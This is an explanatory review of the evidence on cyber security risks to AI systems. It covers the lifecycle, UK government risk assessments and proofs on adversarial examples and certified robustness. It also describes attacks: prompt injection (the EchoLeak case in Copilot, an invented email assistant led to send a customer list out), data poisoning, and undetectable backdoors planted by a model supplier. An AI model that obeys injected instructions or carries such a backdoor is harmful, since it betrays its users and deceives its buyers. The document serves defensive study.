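# Evidence on the cyber security risks of AI systems: vulnerabilities across the lifecycle and weaknesses their defences share

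## AI systems, their lifecycle and what counts as a vulnerability

The cyber security of AI systems is the study of how people can attack systems that rely on artificial intelligence, and of how to stop them. It does not cover the use of AI to attack other computers. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which developers run an algorithm on training data to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, instead of writing out the rules themselves. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam, and a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, learns mostly from text on the web. The field is about twenty years old. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first attacks through training data to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer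 worms, and to 2008, against spam filters (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

### What an AI system consists of

A trained model is a file of numbers. An AI system is that model together with the data, software, hardware, interfaces and people that make it work, and an attacker can start from any of them. A bank's fraud detector, for example, includes the records of past transactions, the servers, the connection through which the payment software submits each new transaction, and the analysts who look at the alerts.

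Vassilev and colleagues divide AI systems into predictive ones, which classify or forecast, and generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. Most industrial applications were still predictive when they wrote. Some generative systems are agents, which can act through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. An attack on an agent may therefore trigger an action such as a bank transfer, rather than just the bad answer a chatbot might give.

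Few organisations build all of this themselves. The datasets, pretrained models, software packages and services that an organisation gets from others form its system's AI supply chain. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary set of requirements, therefore assigns duties to developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who install it in their own infrastructure; and data custodians, who control the data it depends on. The same company can hold all three roles.

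### The four phases of the lifecycle

*Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), an assessment by Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), divides the AI lifecycle into four phases. In the design phase, a team defines the problem the system should solve, gathers and prepares data, chooses algorithms and builds a prototype. Development includes training, in which engineers process the data, run the training algorithm, measure the model's performance and adjust it, usually many times. At deployment, the operator connects the model to other software and opens it to users. Maintenance lasts as long as the system does and consists of monitoring, fixing bugs, installing updates and retraining the model on newer data when its accuracy drops.

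Other bodies divide the lifecycle differently, and the UK government acknowledges that international frameworks do not describe it consistently. NIST's taxonomy has two stages, training and deployment. The UK code adds a fifth phase, end of life, as does the European standard based on it, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). This phase covers the disposal of data and models, since a retired model may still hold data that someone can extract.

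At the detailed end of the range, *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the lifecycle into 32 stages. A new stage begins wherever there is a material change in who has access, what they have access to, or how they reach it. Developers of language models often treat later training on example answers and on people's ratings of answers as a single step. The paper separates them because the person who could corrupt the examples is not the person who could corrupt the ratings, a distinction that a single "development" phase would hide. It acknowledges that this detail adds complexity and suggests that organisations adopt the lifecycle model gradually.

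Four phases are enough to describe when an attacker acts, but the harm may come later. For example, an attacker can insert false data while a team is collecting data in the design phase. The false data can change the model during training but cause no harm until the model is deployed.

### Vulnerabilities and threat models

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that secrets, including the training data and the model's parameters, are not disclosed. Integrity means that the system does what its owner intends. Availability means that users can get a timely response. An attacker could prevent this with inputs that make the model do far more computation than usual. Vassilev and colleagues call confidentiality "privacy", and for generative systems they add a fourth attacker objective, misuse,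 which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce.

Some writers use a wider definition. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines a vulnerability as any weakness that someone could exploit to produce undesired effects, such as incorrect predictions or degraded performance. It also notes that AI has no widely accepted standard for categorising weaknesses, while ordinary software has had shared catalogues for years. Counts of "AI vulnerabilities" from different sources may therefore not be comparable. Under either definition, mistakes that a model makes without anyone causing them are a problem of accuracy, not a vulnerability.

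Whether a weakness matters depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can do, which together make up the threat model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can calculate which small change to an input will move the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between, as when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. An attacker who lacks access can also build an attack on a similar model and try it on the real target. An attack transfers if it works on a different model from the one it was built on. An adaptive attacker knows what defence is in place and designs the attack to beat it.

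White-box tests are useful because they show how a system would fare in the worst case, but the worst case may be rare. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the threat models behind the six most studied attacks with the answers of 271 practitioners. Every threat model applied to at least one practitioner's system, but researchers often gave the attacker access to information that is seldom available in practice. The gap is wider still in network intrusion detection, according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), because outsiders cannot see inside the deployed model and its operators do not design it for outsiders to query.

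Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. This figure means little without the threat model, because the same system may have a rate of 90 per cent for an attacker who holds the model's parameters and 5 per cent for an outsider who has only an email account.

### The main families of attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, so that a model produces a wrong output. For example, a model can classify an altered stop sign as a speed-limit sign. In the simplest formal version, a model *f* classifies an input *x* correctly, and the attacker looks for an *x′* such that *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) while the distance between *x* and *x′* stays below a small bound ε.

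Data poisoning happens earlier in the lifecycle, when an attacker alters training data to change what the model learns. The attacker may want to ruin the model's accuracy in general or make it fail on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small patch of pixels. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the model directly. Because the model behaves normally the rest of the time, ordinary testing is likely to miss the backdoor.

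Two families of attack concern generative models in particular. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a language model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows the text as if it were an instruction. The user is normally the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The two terms overlap in NIST's taxonomy, which also includes "direct" prompt injection, where the text comes from the user.

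Model extraction means copying a model, or part of it, by studying its outputs. A competitor might send many questions to a paid service and train a cheaper model on the responses. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. This can reveal a diagnosis if, for example, a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, because anyone whose record was in the training data must have had that disease.

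In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with something the victim later obtains from an outside source. DSIT describes a July 2023 demonstration in which researchers at Mithril Security altered an open language model to produce false information, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, where anyone could have downloaded it.

### Telling AI-specific weaknesses from ordinary ones

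Some of these attacks have no counterpart in older software, while others are familiar attacks on a new target. DSIT classed a weakness as an AI vulnerability if it emerges only because of AI, and machine learning in particular, and as a software vulnerability if it would persist with no AI present. It gave both labels to weaknesses that can arise from either AI or software.

If an attacker uses an engineer's leaked password to log in to a training server, the weakness is a software vulnerability, because it would be exactly the same if the server held a payroll program instead of a model. DSIT labels weak authentication this way. The attacker may well go on to steal a model, but the classification depends on how they got in, not on what they took.

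An altered training label is harder to classify. Suppose someone changes "fraud" to "legitimate" on several hundred old transactions in a bank's training set. They may have gained access through an ordinary lapse in security, but the effect is specific to AI. A false entry in a normal database corrupts only that entry, whereas these false labels change how the model will treat new transactions. DSIT classes the case as both an AI and a software vulnerability. If a contractor hired to write the labels falsifies them, however, there is no break-in to prevent, and only the AI-specific vulnerability remains.

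Another example is an unprotected interface, where a company puts its model online with no login and no limit on requests. DSIT again uses both labels. The missing login is an ordinary flaw, and a flood of requests could bring down any web service. DSIT labels model extraction through the same interface as AI-specific. A login does not prevent it, because a paying customer can also copy the model by studying its answers. Limiting the rate of requests, which the UK government gives as an example of a suitable control, slows the copying.

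DSIT applied the test unevenly, so some of its labels are less sound than the test itself. For example, it labels insider threats as purely an AI vulnerability, although dishonest employees were a security risk long before machine learning.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, call it an open question whether AI vulnerabilities are distinct from traditional software flaws. One view is that they are distinct because they exploit rules the model has inferred from data. The other is that a command that leaks customers' data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or a language model. The second view is a good guide to how serious a flaw is, but the first is more useful for repair, because a programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, while a model may have no such line. OpenAI gave a similar reason for excluding model safety problems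 from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

### One system through four phases

Consider an invented example. A wholesaler of kitchen equipment wants an assistant that sorts its incoming email and replies to the simple messages.

In the design phase, the team lets the assistant read every mailbox in the company and write to any address, because one broad permission is quicker to arrange than several narrow ones. Its job requires only reading a shared inbox and replying to people who write in. Granting too much permission is an ordinary software weakness, and under the UK government's code, developers and operators should give an AI system only the access its function requires.

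During development, the team downloads a pretrained language model and trains it further on 50,000 old messages. A contractor has labelled each message as urgent, routine or junk, and nobody checks the labels. A contractor working with a fraudulent supplier could carry out a data poisoning attack by labelling that supplier's invoices as routine, and the model would learn to let similar ones through.

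Once the assistant is deployed, anyone who knows the company's address can send text to the model. A stranger's enquiry about ovens might also contain a sentence that leads the assistant to send the customer list to an outside address, an attack called prompt injection. The security firm Aim Security found a flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's internal content. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outsider's email could cause Copilot to retrieve other data and encode it in a request that the attacker could observe, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known exploitation against customers. For *LLMail-Inject* (2025), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues built a simulated assistant much like the wholesaler's and invited the public to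 attack it. The 839 participants produced 208,095 distinct attack texts.

During maintenance, the wholesaler's staff correct the assistant by moving messages between folders, and each month the company retrains the model on those corrections. An attacker can exploit this by sending useful newsletters from one address until enough staff have moved them out of the junk folder. After the next retraining, the assistant classifies mail from that address as legitimate. Batzolis and colleagues describe how, more generally, hostile feedback from a running system can enter the training data and carry a problem into the next version.

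These weaknesses make one another worse. The injected sentence can make the system send the customer list to a stranger only because somebody granted the necessary permission at the design stage. DSIT evaluated each vulnerability without considering how it relates to the others, and a list made that way tends to understate what an attacker can do by combining two modest flaws.

### Kinds of evidence, and why they disagree

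Evidence on such attacks comes from literature reviews, mathematical proofs, experiments, measurements of deployed systems, incident reports and surveys of organisations. These sources can conflict without any of them being wrong. A proof holds for any system that meets its assumptions, and an experiment shows that an attack can work, but not whether anyone uses it. In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues pointed to abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics, unlike the powerful algorithms in many papers. Research also covers attacks more than defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, found 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper among the works that 16 systematic overviews cited. Incident databases depend on press coverage and public submissions, as Piao and colleagues note, so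 they can miss a flaw that a company quietly fixes or an attacker whom nobody detects. In their comparison of research papers with public incidents, adversarial examples, poisoning and model extraction accounted for over half of the papers, while toxic content and false or misleading information made up 47 per cent of the incidents.

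## Literature reviews and government risk assessments

A literature review gathers what other people have published on a question and reports what they found, where they disagree and what nobody has studied. It takes less time than new experiments, so governments often commission one before they write policy. The British government commissioned three on AI security for a policy it opened to public comment in May 2024. Two more followed in 2026.

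### The 2024 risk assessment

For DSIT's assessment, the team from Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, and Manchester Metropolitan University ran two parallel searches, one of government and industry reports and one of peer-reviewed academic papers. The researchers on each search checked the other's selection. They followed PRISMA, a set of rules for systematic reviews under which researchers record how they searched, what they discarded and why. Their search terms included "AI", "risk", "cyber" and "security". They kept only sources in English, set no earliest date and stopped at 10 February 2024. They supplemented the reading with a handful of interviews with clients and experts.

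The team identified 72 risk assessments related to AI and 28 publications connected with government or industry bodies. Of these, 22 discussed collecting and preparing data and 19 discussed model development, but only 7 discussed distribution and maintenance. The team judged that none covered AI-specific risks in every phase of the lifecycle, and intended its own assessment to fill that gap.

The team listed 32 vulnerabilities, with 12 in design, 8 in development, 8 in deployment and 4 in maintenance. It labelled 11 as AI vulnerabilities, 6 as software vulnerabilities and 15 as both.

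| Phase | Vulnerability | What an attacker could do | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Lack of robust security architecture | Get in without permission and insert malicious code or poisoned data | Both |
| Design | Inadequate threat modelling | Poison data by a route the team did not foresee | AI |
| Design | Inadequate output encoding | Run a malicious script in the browser of someone who opens a web page | Software |
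| Development | Susceptibility to input perturbation | Alter an input so that the model gets it wrong | AI |
| Development | Insecure AI supply chain | Hide a backdoor or malware in a component from an outside supplier | Both |
| Deployment | Model stealing | Copy the model for unauthorised use | AI |
| Deployment | Lack of encryption during data transmission | Read or change data as it travels between parts of the system | Software |
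| Deployment | Prompt extraction | Recover the hidden instructions that a developer gave the model | Both |
| Maintenance | Model decay and concept drift | Exploit falling accuracy, or shift the incoming data to change predictions | AI |
| Maintenance | Delayed security patches | Use a known flaw before the operator installs the fix | Both |

There are fewer than 32 distinct weaknesses, because some are repeated. Poor protection of stored or transmitted data appears in three phases under three names, and poor logging appears in two. But "inadequate input validation and sanitisation" appears twice with different meanings. In the design phase it refers to an attacker typing a database command into a web form, and in the development phase to an attacker giving commands to the model itself. One entry, on programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot that suggest insecure code, arguably belongs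 to another subject, because the damage is to software built with their suggestions and can occur without anyone attacking the assistant.

The team used no single rule to assign vulnerabilities to phases. It listed adversarial examples under development, presumably because training produces the weakness, although attackers exploit it once the model is running. It listed model stealing under deployment, which is when the attacker acts. An operator who checked only the deployment entries before a launch would therefore miss adversarial examples, even though attackers could exploit them once the model was running. Five of the six pure software weaknesses are listed under design, including inadequate output encoding, which programmers usually introduce while writing code.

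The team chose not to rank the vulnerabilities, reasoning that a ranking would be subjective and that no existing literature could inform one. That choice was defensible, because a ranking requires some idea of how often attackers use each weakness and how much it harms the victim. But a company that can afford only one improvement cannot tell from the list whether to encrypt its connections or guard against model stealing.

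### How realistic the research is

In *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast examined how researchers study such attacks. They searched two academic databases for work published from 2013 to 2023 and used Google to find guidance from other bodies. From about 18,000 publications, they removed duplicates, irrelevant material and papers from less prominent journals and conferences. They analysed the remaining 415: 323 academic papers, 41 documents from standards organisations, 31 industry reports and 20 government documents.

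Martinez del Rincon and colleagues criticised the threat models. Sixty per cent of the academic papers presented white-box attacks, and 25 per cent assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with training. Most of the research dealt only with image recognition, where attacks are simple to generate, and the team warned that the results do not carry over to other applications. They found no evaluation on a system in real use; the closest were a handful of studies that used realistic testbeds or simulators. They inferred from this lack of field trials that most existing defences would underperform once millions of people had access to the systems.

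White-box attacks can be realistic, because anyone who downloads a public model has its parameters, and so has white-box access to that model and to any product that uses it unchanged. Garraghan (2024), in *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations*, found that over 40 per cent of published attacks on AI systems used publicly available model information or data endpoints. A white-box experiment may be a fair guide to the risk for a company that builds its chatbot on a model from Hugging Face, but a poor one for a bank whose fraud detector nobody outside the bank has seen.

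The search also limited what the Belfast team could find. They used 30 terms, many of them the names of attacks and defences, such as "backdoor attacks" and "differential privacy". The list did not include "prompt injection", "jailbreak" or "agent", so the review covers research on classifiers much better than research on language models. It also does not cover the beginning of the field. The team started in 2013 because they took a paper from that year to be the first on adversarial attacks in machine learning, but attacks through training data are several years older.

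### Many recommendations from few sources

Garraghan, a professor at Lancaster University who also runs the AI security company Mindgard, collected 67 publications to look for remedies. Nearly all were from 2020 or later: 30 from academia, 18 from government bodies, 14 from technology companies, 4 from groups that span several sectors and 1 news article. They contained 45 separate recommendations, of which 27 are technical, such as limiting how many queries a user can send, and 18 are general, such as training staff.

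Thirteen of the technical recommendations belong to the development phase, 7 to operation and maintenance, 4 to deployment and only 3 to design. This seems to contradict Martinez del Rincon and colleagues, who concluded that most research and guidance is about design, with much less on development. The reviewers probably drew the line between the phases in different places. Garraghan put training and the preparation of training data under development, which moves most of the well-known defences there. Counts by phase are therefore hard to compare across reviews.

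Garraghan's most useful finding is that the best-known frameworks, including those of NIST, Google, the non-profit organisations OWASP and MITRE, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), overlap considerably and that several cite one another. A measure recommended by five frameworks may therefore rest on one piece of evidence, or on none. One such recommendation is model distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one in the hope that the copy will be harder to fool. Garraghan traced this recommendation to four publications, but also cited evidence from 2016 that distillation has weaknesses as a defence.

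OWASP and MITRE recommend general controls against model extraction. This category includes at least 16 measures for governance and for limiting data, and Garraghan could not always see how they would prevent the attack. Encryption, for instance, does not help, because a useful model still has to return meaningful answers. He also found very little testing outside the laboratory. Of 23 reported attacks on AI in production, most were demonstrations, and only two included any examination of how well detection or repair worked on the production system.

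Garraghan chose the academic papers partly by his own judgement of their impact, and the company he runs has a commercial interest in the subject. Neither point casts much doubt on the finding about shared sources, because anyone can check it by following the citations. He also argued that the literature treats AI security too much as a separate field, when AI is still software and data running on hardware. The risk assessment labels 21 of the 32 vulnerabilities as wholly or partly software problems, which fits this view.

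### What a count of publications measures

Reviews like these can show which attacks researchers have studied, under what assumptions, and which subjects they have neglected, but not how often attacks happen. The Belfast figure of 60 per cent is a share of papers, and the share of real attackers with full knowledge of a model could be far lower. Researchers publish new, working attacks, but a thief who copies a model has no reason to publish anything, and the victim may prefer to keep quiet. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found that almost no companies had reported attacks on their deployed models, and acknowledged that public sources may not reflect how common such attacks are.

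The same caution applies to the list of 32 vulnerabilities. It has three times as many entries for design as for maintenance, but the literature it draws on also covered maintenance much less. Maintenance may have fewer entries because fewer things go wrong after deployment, or only because fewer researchers have studied that stage.

The reported balance between attack and defence research depends on how reviewers select papers. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues searched databases with a list of terms that included a dozen for defences, and estimated that 29 per cent of research papers mainly highlight risks and 71 per cent propose solutions. Zhang counted the papers that existing overviews cite and found somewhat more on attacks than on defences, but acknowledged that such a count can reflect how the overviews present the field instead of everything the field produces.

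The three reviews of 2024 also had the same sponsor, covered only publications in English and drew on some of the same guidance, so they are not independent sources of evidence. Eight of the 32 entries in the risk assessment cite ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, and the other two reviews also draw on its publications.

### The claim that threats are "broadly similar"

DSIT's May 2024 consultation document, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, also bases a much broader claim on the reviews, that vulnerabilities and threats across AI technologies are "broadly similar to each other". This is the first of the commissioned research's key findings listed in Annex A. According to the annex, the risk assessment also highlighted "significant commonalities in the defensive threats" that all AI technologies face.

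The body of the assessment contains no such finding. Its tables sort vulnerabilities by phase and label them as AI, software or both, but do not sort them by type of AI, and the team did not compare types such as image classifiers and language models. The attack cases it collected span several technologies, from face recognition to chatbots, but the team described them one by one without comparing them.

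When the assessment does mention a particular technology, it mostly points out how the risks differ. It describes label corruption as specific to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have marked with the right answer, and altered inputs as a risk mainly to systems that make decisions. Prompt extraction can only affect a model that works from a prompt, which excludes most fraud detectors and spam filters.

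The claim might still follow indirectly from the list. Unencrypted connections, late patches and weak passwords are equally dangerous whether a system handles bank transactions or messages to a chatbot. If DSIT had such weaknesses in mind, "broadly similar" is a fair description of most of the 32 entries, though an unsurprising one, because ordinary software flaws do not depend on the type of model. The inference is much weaker for the AI-specific vulnerabilities, because a general heading can hide differences between technologies. "Model stealing" is a single entry in the table, but a small classifier and a large language model may not be equally easy to steal. Garraghan notes that the number of queries an attacker needs for extraction differs between model architectures.

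The other reviews do not fill the gap. Garraghan refers to evidence that attacks can transfer between model architectures, which gives the claim some support. But the Belfast team's warning about image recognition, which DSIT published alongside the consultation, counts against it. The claim is a government judgement that readers cannot trace to a comparison in the assessment it cites. It may still be true, but testing it would require experiments that run the same attacks on different technologies.

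The claim matters because DSIT proposed one set of security requirements for all AI technologies. But DSIT also justified the draft's wide scope on the grounds that much of an AI system's complexity lies outside the model and that the system depends heavily on data. Both reasons would hold even if attacks on different kinds of model had little in common.

### The Code of Practice and the European standard

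DSIT based its draft Code of Practice on guidelines the NCSC issued in November 2023, and used the risk assessment and Garraghan's review to develop it. It invited comments on the draft until 9 August 2024. According to DSIT's *AI cyber security* (2025), the government published the final Code on 31 January 2025 as the basis for a global standard, which ETSI issued later that year.

Mindgard matched the draft's 12 principles to relevant publications. It matched ten of them to the same OWASP guide, which illustrates Garraghan's point about shared sources. The reviewers had little to draw on for the maintenance phase. They matched the principle on regular security updates to only one publication, the UK data protection regulator's 2020 guidance on auditing AI, and found none for the principle on communicating with end-users. These requirements may well be sensible, since regular updates are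 standard practice for all software, but they are based more on general experience in cyber security than on research on AI.

### What the 2026 reviews found missing

For DSIT, Edward Austin, Tessa Wilkie and Nick Race of Lancaster University reviewed peer-reviewed research published since 2020. They used data-driven techniques to identify more than 9,100 sources and extract their main themes. That is over twenty times as many sources as the Belfast team analysed. The method is well suited to finding topics that few papers address, but less obviously suited to judging whether an experiment's threat model is realistic.

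Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* lists five gaps:

- **Data integrity:** methods to verify, or formally guarantee, that nobody has tampered with the data a system uses.
- **Infrastructure:** how language models and agents change what developers must do to make the surrounding system secure by design.
- **End-user risks:** the danger that people will rely on false or malicious output.
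- **Provenance:** how outside suppliers developed and trained their models, and what that means for security.
- **Disposal:** how to retire a model safely.

Several of these gaps were already visible in 2024. The risk assessment listed unreliable labels and insecure supply chains as vulnerabilities, and Garraghan's recommendations included cleaning training data and checking that a model file has not changed since its creation. But removing suspicious records does not guarantee that the remaining ones are sound, and checking a file for changes cannot reveal what the supplier did before creating it. The gap in infrastructure research continues one described by Martinez del Rincon and colleagues, who wrote that academics mostly overlooked development, deployment and monitoring.

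Unlike the other gaps, the gap on end-users that Lancaster found partly reflects the scope of the earlier review. The Belfast team counted only risks that involve a deliberate attacker, which excludes cases where a person believes a model's accidental error. The gap's appearance on Lancaster's list therefore does not mean that research on the subject has declined.

Provenance is also central to *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI* (Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues, 2026). A team led from the University of Greenwich carried out the study for the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport. They screened 14,561 academic records published since 2020 and found 43 that met their criteria. They also reviewed 172 documents from security authorities, standards bodies and other organisations, and analysed the sharing platforms GitHub and Hugging Face. Evidence was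 especially lacking on the upstream governance of open-source AI, meaning how people manage a model or software package before others download it. The small number of academic studies could reflect strict criteria as well as a shortage of research. Still, the review included four times as many guidance documents as academic studies, so here too there is more advice than published research to test it.

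Agents received little attention in 2024. None of the 32 vulnerabilities in the risk assessment is specific to them, whereas Lancaster University calls them an emerging threat with significant gaps in research. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) ranks five research gaps. It puts the lack of benchmarks for certain classes of threat first, because two of the other gaps cannot be measured without them. According to the survey, only one gap could be closed completely now, by certifying the components and connections that agents rely on. The 32-stage lifecycle by Batzolis and colleagues shows in finer detail where an attack on a language model could enter, but not how often attackers use each route.

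Researchers have only partly addressed the Belfast team's main complaint, the lack of evaluation in the wild. The LLMail-Inject challenge, which had hundreds of human attackers, was a more demanding test than a laboratory attack on a public dataset. But its email assistant was simulated, so the challenge was the kind of realistic testbed that the team considered the next best option.

Disposal is the one gap where policy has moved ahead of research. The draft Code had no principle on retiring a system. After the consultation, the UK government added an end-of-life principle, which also covers transferring a model or its training data to a new owner. Developers who follow the Code must therefore plan for disposal, which the Lancaster team found researchers have studied too little.

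## Mathematical results on attack and defence

A mathematical proof, unlike a literature review, can cover every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has tried. The best-known proofs in AI security concern altered inputs, hidden backdoors, filters on language models and the privacy of training data.

### Why many tiny changes can add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. It chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose a classifier has 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a small grey photograph, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can change each pixel by 0.02, up or down, so that every change moves the score in the same direction. Each change moves the score by only 0.0002, but together they move it by 2. Random changes of the same size mostly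 cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this argument in general form. If a model has *n* inputs and its weights have average size *m*, an attacker who changes each input by ε can move the score by ε × *m* × *n*. When the weights are similar in size, random changes of ε move the score by about ε × *m* × √*n*, so the attacker moves it about √*n* times as far. That factor is nearly 400 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, but between 5 and 6 for a fraud detector with 30 inputs. The fraud detector is not necessarily safer, since a criminal may be able to change a transaction much more than anyone could change a photograph without a viewer noticing.

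A shift of 2 would change the class of an input with a score of 1, but not one with a score of 20. Small adversarial changes are possible when the score is small compared with the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), according to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). Having many input values is therefore not enough by itself to make a classifier vulnerable, and *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers were not.

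Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from largely linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack on a linear model should therefore work on a deep one too. They calculated whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then moved every pixel one small step in that direction. On images of handwritten digits, with steps of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a deep network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images. Training the network on randomly altered images barely helped, leaving error rates of 86 and 90 per cent in two versions of the test. Training a network on images altered by the attack reduced its error rate to 17.9 per cent.

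*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation's central assumption, that networks behave linearly, by tracing their behaviour between an input and its adversarial version. The networks were not linear along that path, and were less linear there than in random directions. The linear explanation is therefore too simple an account of why the one-step attack works.

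Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a more careful version for convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition. They considered networks with random weights that choose between two classes according to whether a score is above or below zero. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, a single small step in the input changes the answer. This is because the score is unlikely to be large, and it changes steeply with the input at a rate that stays almost constant nearby, so a short move takes it past zero. For a typical input, the necessary change is smaller than the input by a factor of about the square root of the number of input values, which is essentially the smallest possible.

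The theorem covers only untrained networks of fixed depth and excludes ReLU, a very common component, so it does not show that every AI system must have adversarial examples. Its argument also does not apply directly to text, because an attacker can replace a word but cannot change it by a small amount such as 0.02. For trained image classifiers, the evidence is experimental. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of inputs grew, but could not determine whether the cause was geometry or the design of the networks.

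### Certified robustness

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer on a given input. Of these, randomised smoothing works on the widest range of models. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Other researchers proposed the method, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) later showed exactly how much protection it gives.

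The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier gives the winning answer on a share *p* of the noisy copies. The smoothed answer then stays the same for any change to the input shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input. If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28 and the radius R is about 0.64.

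To prove this, Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that gives the winning answer on a share *p* of the original copies, and found the one whose share would fall most after a change of length *r*. That classifier is linear, with a boundary at right angles to the change, and its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.3 reduces the share from 90 per cent to about 75 per cent at worst, and a change of 0.64 can reduce it to 50 per cent, at which point the answer can switch. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to a network of any size.

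A radius of 0.64 is far too small to cover the earlier attack, which changed 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each and so has a length of 2. The certificate would cover that attack only if each change were below 0.0064. A certificate also does not show that an answer is correct, since a smoothed classifier can be reliably wrong. It does not protect against larger changes that a person might still overlook, such as a slight rotation of the image.

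Smoothing reduces accuracy too, because the classifier has to work on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius:

| Certified radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
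| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker could change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds on ImageNet, while a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. Because the operator estimates *p* from a sample, each certificate had a chance of up to 0.1 per cent of being wrong.

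Later theorems extend this result. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) allows a different noise level for each input, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers inputs that combine images and text. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still starts from the 2019 certificate.

### Backdoors that a buyer cannot find

A certificate remains valid even if a dishonest supplier trained the classifier, but it may then certify an answer that the supplier chose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a buyer could discover such tampering. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could build in a backdoor, then sell applicants a service that changes a few digits of their application so that the model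 approves it.

Their first method works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The supplier adds a signature check to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the model gives the supplier's chosen answer instead of its own. A buyer who can only send queries has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The method does not hide the check from someone who reads the model's internals.

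The second method works even against buyers who inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model. This proof applies to a network with one hidden layer of random features. A similar construction for another one-layer network relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables.

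In both cases, the bank can measure average accuracy but cannot rule out a backdoor by testing the model. It could instead supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company trained the model correctly. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the training alone, and the approach does not suit a bank that also relies on the company to decide how to train the model.
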